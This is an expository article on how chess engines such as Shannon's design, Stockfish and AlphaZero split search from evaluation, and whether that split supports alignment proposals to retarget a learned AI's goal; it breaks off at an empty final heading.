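# Search and evaluation in game engines as a model of how AI systems hold goals

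## How a game engine chooses a move

A game engine is a computer program that picks moves in a board game such as chess or Go. Most engines combine a *search*, which compares possible courses of action by working out where they lead, with an *evaluation function*, which scores unfinished positions so that the search can stop before the end of the game. A programmer can often replace the evaluation function without changing the search code. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, treat this arrangement as a model of how a much more capable AI might hold a *goal*, meaning the outcome that its choices steer towards. Under this definition, an AI can have a goal whether or not any separate part of the system holds that outcome.

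### Shannon's division

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) outlined a chess program made up of ten routines. T0 to T7 encode the rules. T0 takes a position and a move and returns the resulting position, T1 to T6 list the moves open to each kind of piece, and T7 combines the lists and removes illegal moves. T8 scores a position. T9 runs the other routines and picks the move.

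The rules routines are a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what follows from an action. With these routines alone, a machine can play legal chess by choosing moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this strategy and generally checkmated it in four or five moves. He published one of the games to illustrate "the utter purposelessness of random play". Even a flawless world model gives a player no direction, so something else has to rank the positions.

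That ranking starts from the *objective*, which is what counts as success when the task is over, such as a win. The objective differs from the *terminal outcome*, the result that the rules fix at the end of a game (win, draw or loss). The rules determine who has won, but not whether a player should aim to win. A parent who tries to lose to a small child plays by the same rules but ranks the three outcomes in reverse.

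### Exact results and approximate scores

A machine that could follow every line of play to its end would need only the rules and an objective to choose a move. The *game tree* has the present position at its root, a branch for each legal move, further branches for each reply, and so on until every line reaches a terminal outcome. *Adversarial Search* (Ewing and Greenwald, 2026), a set of course notes from Brown University, gives the standard way to solve such a tree. The rules set the value of each terminal outcome. One move before the end, the player to move picks the outcome with the best value for them, and the position takes that value. The same step is repeated back to the root. It follows that in chess either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or best play by both sides leads to a draw, but nobody knows which of these is true.

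Shannon wrote the exact result of a position P as f(P), which is +1 if the position is won, 0 if drawn, and −1 if lost. In some games a short formula gives f(P). In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can test a position by writing the pile sizes in binary, one above another with their digits aligned. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player to move is in a lost position. A machine with that formula can play perfectly by looking one move ahead, and Westinghouse had already exhibited such a machine when Shannon wrote.

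Chess has no known formula of this kind, and its game tree is far too large to search completely. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves per position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and a game of 40 moves, which gives 10^120 lines of play. He wrote that at one line per microsecond the first move would take more than 10^90 years, though his figures actually give about 10^106. He also considered a dictionary that lists the correct move for each of some 10^43 positions, and dismissed it as equally impractical. Such a dictionary would nevertheless play perfect chess with no search and no scores inside it.

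What remains is to search part of the way and then estimate. Shannon's illustrative estimate, from White's side, takes the number of each thing that White has, subtracts the number that Black has, multiplies the difference by a weight and adds up the results:

| What the formula counts | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Kings | 200 |
| Queens | 9 |
| Rooks | 5 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 |
| Pawns | 1 |
| Doubled, backward and isolated pawns | −0.5 |
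| Legal moves available | 0.1 |

Doubled, backward and isolated pawns have a negative weight because they are weaknesses. A full formula would have many more terms. The weight of 200 represents checkmate, and Shannon remarked that any number larger than all the other terms together would do.

One term stands for the objective, and all the others are evidence about how the game is likely to go. Shannon acknowledged that this evidence has only statistical validity and that every chess principle probably has counterexamples. The estimate, unlike the exact result, has a more or less continuous range of values. Shannon thought it should, because a player who is a queen up has an easy win, while a player who is a pawn up may have a very hard one. Two players of unlimited intellect would not care about this difference, because they would see the result from the position and either one would resign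 or they would agree to a draw. The approximate score therefore includes a guess about how fallible players will fare from the position, which the exact result does not.

Helmert (2026), in *Board Games*, a lecture from the University of Basel, says an evaluation function should give high scores to positions with a high chance of winning and should be fast to compute, because a slow one leaves less time to search deeply. The weights can be set by human experts or learned. An evaluation function learned from experience, usually by training it to predict the final result, is called a *value function*. Shannon had already sketched a similar idea, in which a higher-level program would vary the coefficients and keep the values that won the most games. The higher-level program would count the wins, and the program playing the games would have only the coefficients to guide it.

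### Minimax

Minimax is the rule by which T9 picks a move. Stanford's *Games*, a set of lecture slides, puts it in one definition. The value V(s, d) of a position s, with d rounds of search still to go, is:

- Utility(s), if the game is over at s;
- Eval(s), the evaluation function's score, if d = 0;
- the highest value among the positions one move on, if it is our turn;
- the lowest value among the positions one move on, with d reduced by one, if it is the opponent's turn.

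The first two lines supply the scores, and the last two only compare them. The slides describe Eval as a "possibly very weak" estimate of what a full search would return, with no guarantee on the size of the error.

Suppose White has two options, L and R, and Black has two replies to each. The numbers below are invented. Each row stands for a whole line of play, since a single reply can't take several pawns.

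| White's option | Black's reply | White's estimated win chance | White's pawns left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L | first | 0.6 | 7 |
| L | second | 0.4 | 6 |
| R | first | 0.5 | 5 |
| R | second | 0.5 | 4 |

When positions are scored by White's chance of winning, Black answers L with the second reply, so L is worth 0.4. R is worth 0.5 whatever Black does, so minimax picks R. (Against an opponent who replied at random, the two moves would be equal, since L also averages 0.5.) When the same positions are scored by the number of White's pawns, L is worth at least 6 and R at least 4, so minimax picks L. Changing the scores changed the move without any change to the search code, which makes search and evaluation attractive as a model of goals.

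The example assumes an opponent who minimises whatever we maximise. Ewing and Greenwald build in this assumption by treating only zero-sum games, in which one player's payoff is the negative of the other's. Win chances are zero-sum, but pawn counts aren't, because Black in an ordinary game is trying to win and has no special interest in White's pawns. This doesn't affect the choice between L and R in the table, since even the worst result of L leaves more pawns than the best result of R.

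But suppose the pawn counts after L were 3 and 7 instead of 7 and 6. Minimax assumes Black will choose the reply that leaves White the fewest pawns, so it would value L at 3 and pick R, which has a value of 4. A Black player who wants to win would answer L with the second reply, which cuts White's win chance to 0.4 and still leaves White all 7 pawns. To handle this case, the programmer has to replace the opponent's line in the definition with a prediction of what Black will do. That prediction requires the old win chances, so the pawn-keeping engine still needs the old evaluation function.

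### Shortcuts inside the search

Plain minimax is also slow. Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side would take about 10^9 evaluations, or more than 16 minutes per move at one microsecond per evaluation. In an experiment he cites, by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered 44 positions. Engines close some of this gap with *heuristics*, shortcuts that reduce the computation a search needs. Some heuristics do not depend on the objective. Alpha-beta pruning, for instance, skips branches that cannot change the answer, whatever the scores measure.

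Some parts of the search depend at least partly on the engine's objective. Shannon proposed a function h(P, M) to decide whether a move M in position P deserved a closer look, with high values for checks, captures and attacks. He favoured checks partly because they leave the opponent few replies, so the line takes little computation to search, whatever the objective. A check may also lead to mate, but that is a reason to examine it only if the objective is mate. Modern engines that learn such a function have a *policy prior*, a learned guess, made before searching, about which moves deserve search.

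The evaluation function and the search also have to suit each other. Shannon's formula gives a meaningless score in the middle of a queen exchange, when White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. Shannon preferred to continue the search until the position was quiet rather than add terms to the formula for every exchange in progress. The formula can ignore pending captures because the search plays them out. A replacement formula that was reliable only in some other kind of position would need a different stopping rule.

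### Two claims about AI systems

Alignment researchers have used this picture to claim that a capable AI might hold its goal in a replaceable part, as a chess engine seems to, and that people could find that part and change it.

The usual reference for the first claim is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally for whatever scores high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Shannon's program meets this definition. His dictionary of 10^43 positions would play better but isn't an optimizer, because it only looks up moves, even though whoever compiled it might have searched for them. To make it keep pawns, somebody would have to rewrite its entries. The paper also gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well because a human designer searched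 for a shape that would. Good results on an objective therefore don't prove that the system represents that objective internally.

The paper then examines when training might lead a neural network to run such a search itself. This would be *learned search*, meaning a search that the network acquired in training and no programmer wrote. If learned search occurs, a further problem is how to make the trained system pursue the objective it was trained on. The paper calls this problem *inner alignment*.

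*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, states the second claim most plainly. It proposes that, with good enough tools for reading a network's internals, we could find its search process and its internal concept of what we want, then make that concept the target of the search. To *retarget* a system is to make it pursue a different objective by changing part of it, without retraining it. The post claims that this would remove the inner alignment problem entirely, and it explicitly assumes that a retargetable search exists in the network.

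The second claim depends on the first, but the first could be true without the second, because a network might have a part that holds its goal in a form that nobody can locate or rewrite. Both claims hold in Shannon's design because he made T8 a separate routine and wrote down what it was for, whereas training doesn't produce such labels.

### What "swapping the evaluation" can mean

The phrase covers changes that are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement over the two claims depends on which change a person means.

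A programmer can give an engine a better estimate of the same objective, either by carefully tuning Shannon's rough coefficients or by replacing his whole formula with a value function trained on millions of games. The engine still plays to win, but it plays better. Such a swap is good evidence that the code is modular, but it provides very little evidence about changing goals. The same is true when altered coefficients give the machine a different "style", as Shannon observed. A heavy penalty for positional weaknesses produces a positional player that still plays for checkmate, because the king term is unchanged.

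The programmer can instead install a new objective, such as the pawn count in the table, and the engine will then choose moves by that measure. This means replacing Utility as well as Eval, because the Stanford definition lists Utility, the score for finished games, separately. If the old scores for mate stay in place and outweigh any number of pawns, the engine will maximize the pawn count until its search finds a forced mate, and will then play the mate.

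The most demanding swap is to give the engine a new objective that it pursues as well as it pursued the old one. If the sign of the king term in Shannon's formula were reversed, the machine's objective would be to get itself mated, but every other term would still reward extra pieces and freedom of movement, which make it harder to lose. Until a mate came within range of the search, the machine would work against its new objective. An engine whose objective is to have many pawns at the end of the game has a milder form of this problem if it counts the pawns on the board now. That count is only a crude estimate of the final number, much as a count of material is a crude estimate of who will win.

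A commenter on the retargeting post made this point using Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine. The commenter agreed that Stockfish's search is retargetable, but said its speed comes from specialised heuristics that work only for winning. An engine set to maximise pawns could not use them, and it would have to recompute its table of solved endgames from scratch. The commenter expected that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would take "an entirely parallel learning process". One can test this by comparing the retargeted engine with an engine built from the start to keep pawns, giving both the same computing time. Comparing the retargeted engine's pawn count with the original engine's win rate would not work, because the two are in different units.

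## Stockfish: a replaceable evaluation in a search tuned for winning

Between 2020 and 2023 the developers of Stockfish replaced its evaluation function with a completely different one and kept the same kind of search. The new function estimated more accurately who would win, so the objective did not change. Giving Stockfish a new objective would be a harder test of the idea that search and goal can be separated, and how hard depends on how the search saves time.

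### Alpha-beta pruning

In the earlier example, White's option R is worth 0.5 whatever Black replies, while L is worth 0.6 after Black's first reply and 0.4 after the second. Alpha-beta pruning can deal with this in three steps:

1. The engine searches R, gets 0.5, and records that number as *alpha*, the best score White has secured so far.
2. It moves on to L and tries Black's second reply, which scores 0.4.
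3. Black can now hold L to 0.4 or less, and White already has 0.5 from R, so the engine drops L without looking at Black's other reply.

A second number, *beta*, is the lowest score to which Black can already hold White. If White has a move worth beta or more in some position, Black can do at least as well by avoiding that position, so the engine skips White's remaining moves there.

Alpha-beta always gives the same final score as plain minimax, but the number of positions it skips depends on the order in which it examines moves. If the engine had started with Black's first reply to L, the 0.6 would not have let it skip the other reply. Suppose every position has b legal moves and the engine looks d half-moves ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player. Plain minimax scores b^d final positions. If alpha-beta always examines the best move first, it scores b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where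 ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. With 30 legal moves and six half-moves, that is 53,999 positions instead of 729 million.

An engine can't identify the best move before searching, so it approximates. It searches one half-move deep, then two, then three, and uses the results of each round to order the moves in the next.

Stockfish also discards many branches that alpha-beta would keep, because they look unpromising. According to Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 considers about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50, where a normal position offers 20 to 40. That makes roughly 640 million positions in total (1.5^50). With the same number of positions, alpha-beta with perfect move ordering and no other pruning would fall just short of depth 11. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Stockfish, because many of its lines stop long before depth 50 and, according to the FAQ, it sometimes misses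 short mates that plain minimax would find. Still, most of its depth comes from guesses about which moves are worth searching, and the objective enters the search through those guesses.

### From a hand-written formula to a small network

Until 2020, Stockfish used a formula like Shannon's to score positions, with terms for material, pawn structure, king safety and mobility. Experts wrote the terms, and the project tuned them on Fishtest, a system that plays huge numbers of test games on volunteers' computers. On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced an alternative, an efficiently updatable neural network (NNUE), a design that programmers first used for shogi (Japanese chess). A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the engine recomputes only the parts that depend on them.

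Even with this trick, the network was slower than the formula. *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports that using the network halved the engine's speed, from about 100 million positions per second to 50 million. (Leela Chess, an engine with a far larger network, managed 40,000.) The network's better scores more than made up for the lost speed. In 60,000 fast games against the hand-written version, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543. It scored 63% of the points, a gain of about 93 points on the Elo scale, which converts rating differences into expected match scores. In a test with longer games on eight processor threads, the gain was 89 Elo points.

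For a while the engine used both evaluations in the same game. An August 2020 patch, described in the archived wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, applied the network when material was fairly balanced and the old formula otherwise, which gained another 20 Elo. The developers removed the formula in 2023. According to the commit message, reposted in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele* (2023), the formula made up roughly a quarter of the code and had become unimportant for the engine's strength. *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, describes the formula as about 250 Elo weaker than the network and dates its removal to August, though the repost is from July.

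Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the formula, and it gained up to 27 Elo over its predecessor. Version 18 was released on 31 January 2026 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*) and gained up to 46 Elo over version 17. Stockfish 19, the current version, was also released in 2026 and gained up to 44 Elo more.

So the evaluation can be replaced, but replacing it also led to changes in the search, even though the old and new functions estimate the same thing. The announcement of Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, attributes the engine's jump in strength to both the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole".

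### What the network predicts

The project trained the first networks on evaluations of millions of positions, which came from searches of moderate depth. A network trained this way learns to guess immediately what a search would have found. *TL;DR*, a post on the TalkChess forum, gives the error that chess programmers usually minimise in training:

(σ(output) − target)²

Here σ maps any score to the range from 0 to 1, and the target is a mix of σ(search score) and the game's actual result. The developers began collaborating with the Leela project for Stockfish 14, and for version 19 they used a strong Leela network to rescore hundreds of billions of training positions.

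The network therefore has no separate term for winning like the 200 points Shannon's formula gave the king. Its weights favour winning positions because the training scores came from engines playing to win. The objective is explicit in the search code, which gives fixed scores to checkmates and draws.

Engines used to report their scores in pawns. The network's scores have much less to do with material, so the project now defines a score of +1.0 as a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent. Stockfish's *WDL model*, the documentation for the conversion, specifies that this holds at move 32 in Fishtest's longer games. Stockfish's search code from 2025 contains a rough version of the conversion:

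- win chance = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b))
- loss chance = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b))

The rest is the chance of a draw. In these formulas v is the engine's internal score, a is 356, and b depends on the material on the board. With b at 100, the formulas give:

| Internal score v | Win | Draw | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 178 | 14% | 85% | 0.5% |
| 356 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% |
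| 712 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |

These formulas are in the search code, which uses their curvature to compute a quantity the programmers named risk tolerance. Replacing only the network would therefore leave a model of win chances in the search.

### Keeping pawns until move 40

The commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* who doubted that Stockfish could be redirected efficiently proposed a specific target, "the max number of pawns you ever have". Taken literally, White meets this target before the first move, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. A workable version is the number of pawns White has left at move 40, with a score of zero for any game that ends earlier. If the engine instead counted White's pawns whenever the game ended, it could score eight by getting checkmated quickly.

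Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, divided a typical chess program into board description and move generation, tree search, and evaluation. The move generator needs no change because the rules are the same, but the scores for finished games change, and the search relies on the old scores in several places. One shortcut abandons a line when the engine has already found a faster mate elsewhere. Another assumes that a player who can repeat the position can get at least a draw. The programmer would have to rewrite or remove both.

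Alpha-beta is sound only if Black is trying to reduce White's pawns. In the earlier example, R guarantees four pawns, and L leaves three or seven depending on Black's reply. The engine searches R, sets alpha to 4, finds that the first reply to L leaves three pawns, and drops L without searching the second. If Black plays to win, Black would choose that second reply, which leaves seven.

Alpha-beta inherits minimax's assumption that the game is zero-sum. Stockfish relies on this assumption when it keeps one score per position and reverses the sign to get the other side's score. To predict a Black player who wants to win, the engine would need the old win chance as a second score. A reply that is bad for White's pawns would no longer limit the position's score, because Black might have no reason to play it. The programmer could keep alpha-beta by assuming that Black tries to minimize White's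 pawns, but the engine would then play for the most pawns it can guarantee and miss chances like the seven pawns after L.

If Black plays against the new target, the search can use a shortcut that isn't available when the target is winning. Pawns never come back, so a position with five white pawns can't lead to more than five at move 40. If White already has another move that guarantees five, the engine can stop searching a move once it finds a reply that leaves White with five. This follows from the rules, so the engine doesn't need training to discover it.

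The pruning margins transfer badly to a new evaluation. Stockfish's *General terms* describes futility pruning as skipping quiet moves when the current score is too far below alpha, because such moves seldom improve a position much. In the 2025 code, the margin grows by 110 units per half-move of remaining depth, before some deductions. At depth three it is 330, a little less than the 356 that represents an even chance of winning. If the new evaluation returned a number from 0 to 8, no difference could reach 330, and the engine would never prune this way. This would not cause mistakes, but it would make the engine much slower.

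Rescaling the count would fix the units but leave the assumption in place. For an engine that tries to keep as many pawns as possible, a quiet move that defends a pawn may well be the best move on the board. Under another rule in the code, the search stops considering quiet moves after it has tried a set number of moves. At depth three the limit is 6, or 12 if the position has been improving. If the defensive move comes after that limit in the list, the engine will miss it.

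The developers chose such numbers by their effect on game results. XInTheDark (2024) retuned several search constants, and the developers accepted the change after two trials on Fishtest. The first trial took 14,880 games, with 3,890 wins and 3,652 losses, and the second took 24,984. The same procedure could tune the constants for a goal about pawns if it compared pawn counts instead of game results, but somebody would have to run it again.

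Move ordering adapts more easily, because Stockfish fills tables during the search with a record of which moves have produced cutoffs, and tries those moves earlier in similar positions. If the scores measured pawns, the tables would fill with moves that save pawns. Stockfish 18 also makes heavy use of correction history, a related device that adjusts evaluations according to patterns found during the search. The engine rebuilds both in every game. The starting values and the sizes of the adjustments come from tuning for wins, but the method works for any score.

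Stockfish also saves its results in a *transposition table*, so that it can search a position once even if two orders of moves lead to it. The key it uses to look up results ignores the move number. This causes errors with the pawn target, because a position's value then depends on when it arises. If Black can win a pawn in three moves, White keeps that pawn when the position arises at move 39 but loses it when the position arises at move 30. One search can reach the same position at different move numbers, for instance when each side takes two moves to bring a piece to a square it could have reached in one.

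Adding the number of moves left to the key solves the problem, but fewer positions then match a stored result. Ordinary chess has a mild form of the same problem, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The 2025 code includes a workaround that its comments describe as partial. Once 90 half-moves have passed without either, the engine no longer uses a stored result to cut off a line.

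The commenter's most extreme example was the *endgame tables*, files that list the exact result of every position with few pieces. Stockfish can use tables for up to seven pieces, which take up about 17 terabytes. They record wins, draws and losses, so programmers would have to compute new ones for pawn counts, with a separate layer for each number of moves left. But the old tables would still help predict the moves of a Black player who wants to win. The engine would also lose little strength without tables, at least judging by ordinary chess, where the Chessprogramming wiki puts their value to Stockfish 15 at 2.7 Elo.

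Tablebases may add so little partly because the network has absorbed some of what they contain. Uski pointed out in *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?* that the developers of one network had used tablebases to correct its training data.

The commenter's case is strongest for the remaining part, the network. Its inputs describe the board and would serve any objective, though the developers have added features that improved results at winning. Its weights, however, estimate the wrong quantity. The programmers could start with games between ordinary engines, which would show how many pawns usually survive when neither side is playing to keep them. For better estimates they would need games by an engine that is playing to keep them, and a better engine would in turn produce better games. They could reuse the training software and the network design, but they would still need the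 "entirely parallel learning process" that the commenter predicted, which goes beyond retargeting.

The network becomes less important as move 40 approaches. Five moves before the end, the engine has only ten half-moves left to search and can count the surviving pawns directly.

### How much would the lost efficiency matter?

The commenter concluded from the example that training favours methods that do a lot with limited computing time, and that such methods tend to be specialised. For equally good heuristics to even exist for a new objective, something like the *strategy-stealing assumption* would have to hold. This is roughly the idea that a strategy which works for one set of goals has a counterpart that works about as well for another. The commenter also expected heuristics to multiply a system's speed, as a good sorting algorithm does compared with shuffling a list at random until it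 is in order. Stockfish's pruning does this, since a saving at each half-move compounds with depth.

One reply was that Stockfish is the wrong kind of system to generalise from, because the AI systems that matter most for catastrophic risk would be general. To handle many tasks, including ones absent from their training, such systems would need methods that carry over from one objective to another. The commenter answered that a general system can still be much better at some tasks than others. Humans are general, yet they are much better at seeking status than at building large cubes of iron. A general AI might likewise have excellent heuristics for pursuing whatever its training rewarded and poor ones for pursuing human values.

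The move-ordering tables give the reply some support, because they show that a program can contain a method for producing heuristics as well as fixed ones. But the tables contribute much less to Stockfish than its network and tuned constants do, and nobody in the thread offered a measurement of how much each kind of heuristic would contribute in a more general system.

Another participant accepted the inefficiency but questioned whether it mattered, because nobody was asking a redirected AI to pursue human values as skilfully as it had pursued its old objective. If people could redirect all the relevant systems, those systems might do the job inefficiently "but well enough to save the day". The commenter replied that even moderate competition would make the gap important, and that it would be much larger than a factor of ten. They compared it to the gap between somebody who has only support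 vector machines, an older, more limited machine-learning method, and somebody who has the gradient-based training behind modern neural networks.

Stockfish's history suggests that both could be right about different situations. With its old formula, Stockfish is 250 Elo weaker than with the network and would score about 19% of the points in a match between the two. That is hopeless in an engine championship, but the weaker version would still beat any human. A deficit of that size could decide the outcome if redirected systems face rivals that nobody has redirected, but it might hardly matter if they face only a task. However, the 250 points measure the effect of a worse estimate of winning. A pawn-keeping Stockfish with untuned pruning and no network of its own could be much further behind an engine built for the purpose.

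## AlphaZero: one network that guides the search and scores the positions

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess without the hand-tuned pruning rules that make Stockfish hard to redirect. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned each game by playing against itself. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish 8, which still used a hand-written formula to score positions, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

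AlphaZero uses a single neural network to compute both a policy prior, which gives a probability for each legal move in a position, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates the final result for the player to move. The search code and its constants are the same for chess, shogi and Go, except for some random noise that the programmers scaled to the usual number of legal moves. The search code therefore contains very little about how to win at chess. AlphaZero has to learn which moves are worth searching, and the policy prior contains that knowledge.

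### Monte Carlo tree search

Earlier Go programs scored a position by playing partly random games from it to the end, called *rollouts*, and averaging the results. They called the method *Monte Carlo tree search*, after the casino. AlphaZero keeps the name but uses the network's value instead of rollouts. It builds its game tree one position at a time, and each addition, called a simulation, takes four steps:

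1. Selection: starting from the position on the board, the search follows the most promising move at each position, according to the rule below, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expansion: it adds that position and its legal moves to the tree, and stores the network's prior for each move.
3. Evaluation: it takes the network's value for the new position, or the actual result if the game is over there.
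4. Backup: it returns along the same path, adds one visit to each move, and includes the new value in each move's average. The sign alternates from one move to the next, because a good result for White is a bad one for Black.

The selection rule picks the move a with the highest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

where

- s is the current position in the simulation;
- Q(s,a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through a, or 0 if there have been none;
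- P(s,a) is the policy prior for a;
- N(s,a) is the number of visits to a so far;
- N(s) is the total number of visits to all the moves at s;
- c sets how much weight the search gives to exploration.

Early on, the second term dominates and the search mostly follows the prior. As a move gets more visits, its second term shrinks and its average value counts for more. While a move goes unvisited, its second term slowly grows because N(s) keeps rising, so the search eventually visits every move with a prior above zero. *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero* (Straka, 2024) says that c starts at 1.25 and increases slowly with the number of visits, and that the AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero papers never discuss why the rule has this form. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

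AlphaZero's search averages values where minimax takes the best or worst one. In the earlier example, Black's two replies to L left White with win chances of 0.6 and 0.4, so minimax valued L at 0.4. AlphaZero's search might begin by visiting each reply once, which gives an average of 0.5. But it favours moves that are good for Black when it is Black's turn, so it visits the second reply more and more often and the average falls towards 0.4. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging suits a neural network because the network's errors tend to cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the root.

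### How the network learns

AlphaZero starts with random weights and plays against itself, with 800 simulations per move. For every position it stores the share of visits that each move received, π, and the final result of the game for the player to move, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value, p(a) is its prior for move a, and the sum runs over the legal moves. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages large weights.

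The first term fits the value to the final result. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training moves the value up. The second term fits the prior to the visit counts. If 600 of the 800 simulations went through one move and 200 through another, this term is lowest when the priors are 0.75 and 0.25. The next search from a similar position starts with those priors, so it wastes fewer simulations and can look further ahead. The network then has better visit counts to learn from.

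### Where the objective enters

Before training, the objective is only in the code that scores finished games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list what a programmer would have to replace for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, to learn a different game: the rules (including how to score a finished game), the grid format of the input, and the symmetries of the Go board. A programmer who wanted an AlphaZero that tries to lose at chess could reverse the sign of the game outcome z and train from scratch.

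After training, the objective affects the search in three places. The search still scores finished games as +1, 0 or −1, the value output estimates those scores for unfinished games, and the policy prior directs simulations towards moves that led to good scores. (AlphaZero's rule for resigning is a minor fourth place. In matches it resigned at a 5% win rate, and an engine that was trying to keep its pawns would have no reason to.)

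A programmer who swapped the evaluation would naturally change the first two together, like Utility and Eval in minimax. The policy prior is easier to overlook because it doesn't look like a score. Even the value output may be a prediction rather than a goal, but that is a separate question.

The two outputs are also hard to separate within the network because they share most of its layers. In the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, 79 layers serve both outputs, followed by two layers for the policy and three for the value. Silver and colleagues found that combining two separate networks into one added around 600 Elo points. They attribute this partly to more efficient computation, but mainly to training that pushes the shared layers to learn features useful for both outputs.

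If a programmer retrained the whole network for a new value, the priors would also change, in ways nobody had chosen. Retraining only the last three layers would leave the priors unchanged, but those layers would have to estimate the new quantity from features that training had selected for predicting wins and visit counts. A separate value network avoids both problems but requires extra computation for every position.

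### Replacing only the value output

Suppose the programmer takes that last option and installs a perfect value function and new terminal scores for a new objective, but leaves the policy prior unchanged. White has two moves, A with a prior of 0.99 and B with a prior of 0.01. Every position the search reaches through A has a value of 0 under the new objective.

B's value also starts at 0, the default for an unvisited move, so the search compares only the second terms of the selection rule. Since c and √N(s) are the same for both moves, B gets its first visit when 0.99/(1 + N(A)) falls below 0.01, which takes 99 visits to A. This number would be the same even if B were certain to succeed under the new objective, because the network hasn't yet evaluated the position that B leads to.

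Once the search has tried B, it can correct the prior quickly. If B turns out to be worth 0.5, all of the next 700 simulations go to B as well, and the engine plays it. The damage is a delay, and the length of the delay depends on how good A is. With c fixed at 1.25, the selection rule gives:

| Value of A under the new objective | Visits to A before the first visit to B |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 4 |
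| −0.1 | 44 |
| 0 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 217 |
| 0.2 | 431 |
| 0.5 | 1,793 |

If the old favourite is bad under the new objective, the search soon tries other moves. If the old favourite is fairly good but another move is better, a short search can miss the better move. With A at 0.5 and B at 0.9, a search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, would never try B. (The slow increase in c reduces the last figure in the table to about 1,600, which is still more than 800.) In a match with a minute per move, AlphaZero examines nearly five million positions per move, so a delay of 1,793 visits at the root lasts about a fiftieth of a second.

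The units of the new value also matter. If the programmer scored positions by the raw number of White's pawns and A kept five, the search would make about 160,000 visits before turning to B. The programmer would have to rescale the new scores, as Stockfish's pruning margins also require.

Delays multiply when a plan needs several unlikely moves in a row. Suppose each of White's moves in the plan has a prior of 0.01, Black's replies are forced, and all the values are 0 until the plan is complete. About one simulation in a hundred goes through B. The position after B needs about a hundred visits of its own before the search tries the next unlikely move, and so on:

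| Unlikely moves in the plan | Simulations needed to complete it | Time at 80,000 per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | about a millisecond |
| 2 | 10,100 | an eighth of a second |
| 3 | about 1 million | 13 seconds |
| 4 | about 100 million | 21 minutes |

If the prior for each of these moves were 0.5, the search would complete the four-move plan in 30 simulations.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the values stay at 0. A perfect value function would give a high value to the position after a good plan's first move, so Q for that move would rise immediately and most later simulations would follow it. The multiplication happens when the new value function is too weak to detect a plan from its early moves, which is also when search is most needed. A retargeted engine is likely to be in this situation often, at least at first, because its value function is new.

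A programmer could shorten the first delay by evaluating every legal move once, whatever its prior. This would take about 30 evaluations per chess position instead of one, and would help only with moves whose merit is visible straight away.

The old prior is still useful for predicting the moves of a Black player who wants to win. As with Stockfish, the search would then also need the old value as a second score, so it would store two averages for each move.

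### What the visit counts record

In the example, B rarely led to wins, so its average value was low and earlier searches gave it few visits, which led to its prior of 0.01. A position might offer one move that sacrifices two pawns for an attack on the king and another that defends both pawns. If the attack usually wins, most simulations go to it, and training raises its prior. For an engine with the same prior and the objective of keeping pawns, the defensive move would be better, but the prior would direct the search towards the sacrifice.

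The network learns only the visit shares, not the reasons for the visits. Some of those reasons would also apply to other objectives. For example, throwing away the queen hurts both a player who wants to win and one who wants to keep pawns, since the queen can defend them. But a low prior on a move that loses the queen looks exactly like a low prior on a move that misses a mate, so a programmer can't tell from the numbers which one to keep for the pawn-keeping player and which to delete.

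Training on visit counts also tends to preserve the existing priors, because a move with a low prior gets few visits, and the network then learns to give it a low prior again. AlphaGo Zero counters this in its training games by replacing a quarter of each prior at the root with random noise. If B's share of the noise were one half, its prior would rise from 0.01 to about 0.13, and the search would try it after six visits to A rather than 99. The noise affects only the first move of each simulation, so it would do little to help the search find a plan whose low-prior moves come later.

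The original AlphaGo provides some evidence that choosing which moves to search is a different problem from choosing the best move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes training a policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improving a copy of it by self-play. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original when both played without search, but the original worked better inside AlphaGo's search. The paper's tentative explanation is that humans choose a diverse range of promising moves, while the improved network concentrated on the single best one. A more diverse prior would probably also be easier to redirect, because fewer moves would start with a prior near zero.

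### How much each part contributes

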